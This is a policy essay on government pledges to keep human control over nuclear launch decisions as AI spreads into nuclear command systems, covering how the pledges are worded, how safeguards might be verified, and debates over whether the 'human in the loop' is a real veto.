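| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) |
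| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision | Nuclear Posture Review |
| Pakistan | 2024 | It is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" | Endorsement of a summit document |
| United States and China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement after a meeting of presidents |
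| US Congress | December 2024 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statute |
| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | White paper |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Speech in Geneva |
| Russia | Spring 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report to the NPT conference |
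| United States | May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | National report to the NPT conference |

Most of these promises are statements of policy, which a government could replace by publishing a new one, and none is a treaty. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 is law, but it declares a policy about what AI "should not" do, which is weaker than a ban.

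Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the 2024 statement with China was a sentence that appeared in both countries' accounts of a meeting, and that he wouldn't call it an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former colleague, recalled that in mid-2021 he suggested making a promise about AI. Defense Department officials thought the idea was weird, and it got into the 2022 review partly because they had more important things to argue about.

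The American wording has since become looser. In 2022 it required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision, but the 2026 version omits that phrase. The old text seems to require a person at every critical step, while the new one might be satisfied by one person somewhere in the process. The change may be accidental, and the Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation.

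### Russia and the Shenzhen summit

Russia was the last of the five NPT-recognised nuclear powers to make such a statement. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint. But it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define it. The 2026 report extended the idea of human control to nuclear weapons. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article on the report, called the line new and encouraging. The line describes what Russia says it already does, and it leaves "decisive" undefined.

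A few months earlier, Russia and the other nuclear powers had opposed a UN resolution that Mexico sponsored and the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. It urges them to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command systems under human control and prevent it from initiating a decision on nuclear use by itself. Most of them had already said something similar, so perhaps they objected to other countries telling them what to publish.

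In November 2026, Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States, the three largest nuclear powers, were discussing an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear sphere. Russia was wary of formal restrictions on command systems, according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*.

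The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It mentions neither AI nor human control, though the dialogue could still cover AI. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration sets out no steps for managing nuclear risks.

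### What the promises leave open

A promise about the decision to launch covers only the end of a long process. McGuire agrees with that limit and wants only the decision itself reserved for the president. McGuire expects AI to be very useful for early warning, and calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the American position as keeping AI out of NC3.

AI already does some of the earlier work. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to" the command's mission and help it interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted this testimony in a speech that July. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient.

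Suppose planners have twelve possible responses to an attack, four of them nuclear, and software chooses three to show the president. If all three are nuclear, the president still makes the decision, which is consistent with the statement that China and the United States share. The American, British and French texts go further because they also cover "informing" the decision. But it is unclear how much a person has to do to count as "in the loop". According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, the phrase has historically meant someone who verifies and analyses what the system reports, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision. An officer who reads out an AI summary does much less, yet could also be described as in the loop. SIPRI finds that governments have not agreed on the meaning of either "human in the loop" or "human control".

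The promises are also limited to nuclear weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop safeguards that kept its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The dispute was not about nuclear launch, but Kimball warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate conventional and nuclear command systems, so a fault or cyberattack in one could affect the other.

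### Do old orders count as human control?

A machine that launches under a rule the president approved ten years earlier could arguably comply with the 2024 US-China sentence, which concerns only the decision. Under Wu's distinction between deciding and executing, the president made that decision and the machine only carries it out. The machine would be harder to reconcile with the American texts, which also require a human when the decision is executed.

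Counting the act of switching on a machine as a "positive human action" would stretch the words of Section 1638, because the person who does it does not yet know whether there will be anything to execute. The Pentagon's 2012 definition is stricter and requires a human operator to select and authorise the specific targets. A person who can only interrupt a system that would otherwise go ahead is "on the loop" instead. Perimeter would probably pass the stricter test if its duty officers were free to refuse. The fully automatic version that Soviet planners considered would fail it, even though an official would have had to switch that on too.

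Britain promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, but a submarine commander opens the letter of last resort, which contains the prime minister's orders, only when the politicians are probably dead. Either an order can count as political control after the prime minister who gave it has died, or Britain stops keeping its promise when the commander opens the letter. If a dead prime minister's order does count, the wording contains no reason why it would stop counting if a computer carried it out.

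AI Frontiers argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, already want to keep the launch decision for themselves. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. This is a good reason to doubt that such leaders would let a machine make the decision in peacetime. It is less reassuring about a leader who expects to be killed, and it doesn't limit what AI may do before the decision reaches the leader.

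### Turning the principle into rules

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Kimball's speech offers several. AI that helps with early warning or launch would stay physically disconnected from launch authority. AI-assisted software would not select targets for war plans or during a nuclear war. States would regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools their command systems use and what safeguards they have. They would also move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This last change would probably help the person in the loop the most, because that person usually lacks time to check a warning.

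These rules would be difficult to check. Physical separation is the easiest to verify in principle, because an inspector can trace a cable more easily than read a million lines of code. But a map of the cables would help an attacker, so no government is likely to let a rival's inspectors in. Even if everyone obeyed the rule, an officer could defeat its purpose by typing the machine's recommendation into the launch system. The ban on target selection is harder still to check, since a finished target list looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the targets. Outsiders could compare reports to the expert group with budgets and public testimony, but that would work better for the United States than for China or Russia, which publish less.

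An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, whether or not a human is in the loop. Such a limit has the advantage of addressing the outcome directly. If states chose one accidental launch in 10,000 years, nobody could confirm that rate from experience. Engineers would have to estimate it from the failure rates of individual parts, as they do for nuclear reactors, and such estimates leave out faults nobody has thought of. The estimate might still be worth making, because each government would have to write down what could go wrong.

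Governments are short of basic tools for judging their own plans to add AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing such proposals.

A country could also bind itself by law. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a nuclear launch. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, recommended legislation of this kind as a way to build confidence with China. A law would be harder to abandon than a posture review, and Congress could demand evidence of compliance in secret. But China would never see that evidence, so it would still have to take much of US compliance on trust.

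### Is the person there to take the blame?

Wu would expect most of this effort to be misdirected. Wu argues that people under extreme time pressure mostly follow protocols and standing orders, so the apparent choice was usually made earlier. Wu calls the person in the loop a "political technology" whose presence preserves the idea that the state chose its action, gives lawyers and historians somebody to hold responsible, and keeps the arrangement legitimate at home and abroad. Wu says these functions matter but should not be mistaken for an ability to stop a launch, because real control comes from setting thresholds, conditions and backups beforehand.

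Some official statements hold a person responsible without saying what that person must be able to see or prevent. China's white paper says that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility", and Russia's 2024 comment also treats the human decision-maker as the one who bears it.

Wu's claim that leaders only followed a protocol is in some tension with the rest of the paper, which holds that killing leaders used to help an attacker because retaliation depended on their decision. If they only followed a protocol, it is odd that their decision mattered so much. Wu could answer that a launch may need a signature even if the signatory always signs, so killing the signatory still stops it. That answer is consistent, but it makes the claim about human choice a factual one, and Wu does not test it against cases. It is hard to describe Stanislav Petrov, for example, as carrying out an earlier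 decision.

A veto can also be valuable if it is almost never used. Suppose faults would cause a mistaken launch once in 20 years, and an officer would refuse to carry out 70 percent of those launches. The officer would use the veto about once in 29 years, longer than most military careers, but mistaken launches would fall to one in 67 years. Someone who looked only at the officer's record might see decades of obedience and conclude that the post was ceremonial.

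### How to recognise a real veto

A long record without refusals is therefore weak evidence either way. It would be more useful to know what happens if the officer does nothing. If the weapons don't launch, the officer's approval is at least necessary. If they launch after a countdown, the officer has to act to prevent it, and being confused or unconscious has the same effect as agreeing.

Drills could show whether an officer's judgement helps distinguish attacks from false alarms. Suppose two officers each face 50 simulated attacks and 50 simulated false alarms, and each refuses to launch 20 times. The first refuses during ten attacks and ten false alarms, so the refusals are unrelated to the evidence. The second refuses during one attack and 19 false alarms. Only the second officer's veto is much use, though both have the same authority and refuse equally often. Officers who know they are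 in a drill may refuse more freely than they would in a war, which would make the veto look somewhat more useful than it is.

It would also help to know what happened to people who refused, and whether they had time and information of their own. A government could collect this about its own forces without telling anyone. If it did not, there would be good reason to suspect that it valued the officer mainly for the reasons Wu gives.

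### Who would be responsible for a mistaken launch

If a person must approve every launch, whoever approves a mistaken one is likely to be blamed. This is fair if that person could have found the error. But suppose an officer has two minutes, sees only an AI summary that puts the chance of a real attack at 97 percent, and approves the launch. The officer has some responsibility, but most of it belongs to the people who gave the officer so little time and information. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticises a common defence of military AI, that it only supports decisions and a human remains responsible. In this example, that defence would be formally correct but would understate the designers' responsibility.

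Wu assigns responsibility to those who design, authorise and sustain the system. This is more convincing in the case of the officer who has two minutes, but it could leave each person with very little responsibility. A president might approve a launch rule in 2030, three successors might leave it in force, and a contractor might update the warning software in 2049, a year before the system launches by mistake. Wu accepts that no single person would be at fault in such a case and says that political communities must bear the responsibility together. In practice, the presidents and the contractor could all blame one another. Requiring every new president to renew the rule, and a named official to approve each software change, would at least make that harder.

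Wu also argues that blame after an irreversible disaster is only symbolic, because it changes nothing. Blame cannot recall a missile, but people who expect to answer for a system have a reason to test it more carefully before they switch it on. Most errors in warning systems have also ended as false alarms rather than disasters, so investigators can still ask the officer why they believed the machine and ask its designers why it was wrong.
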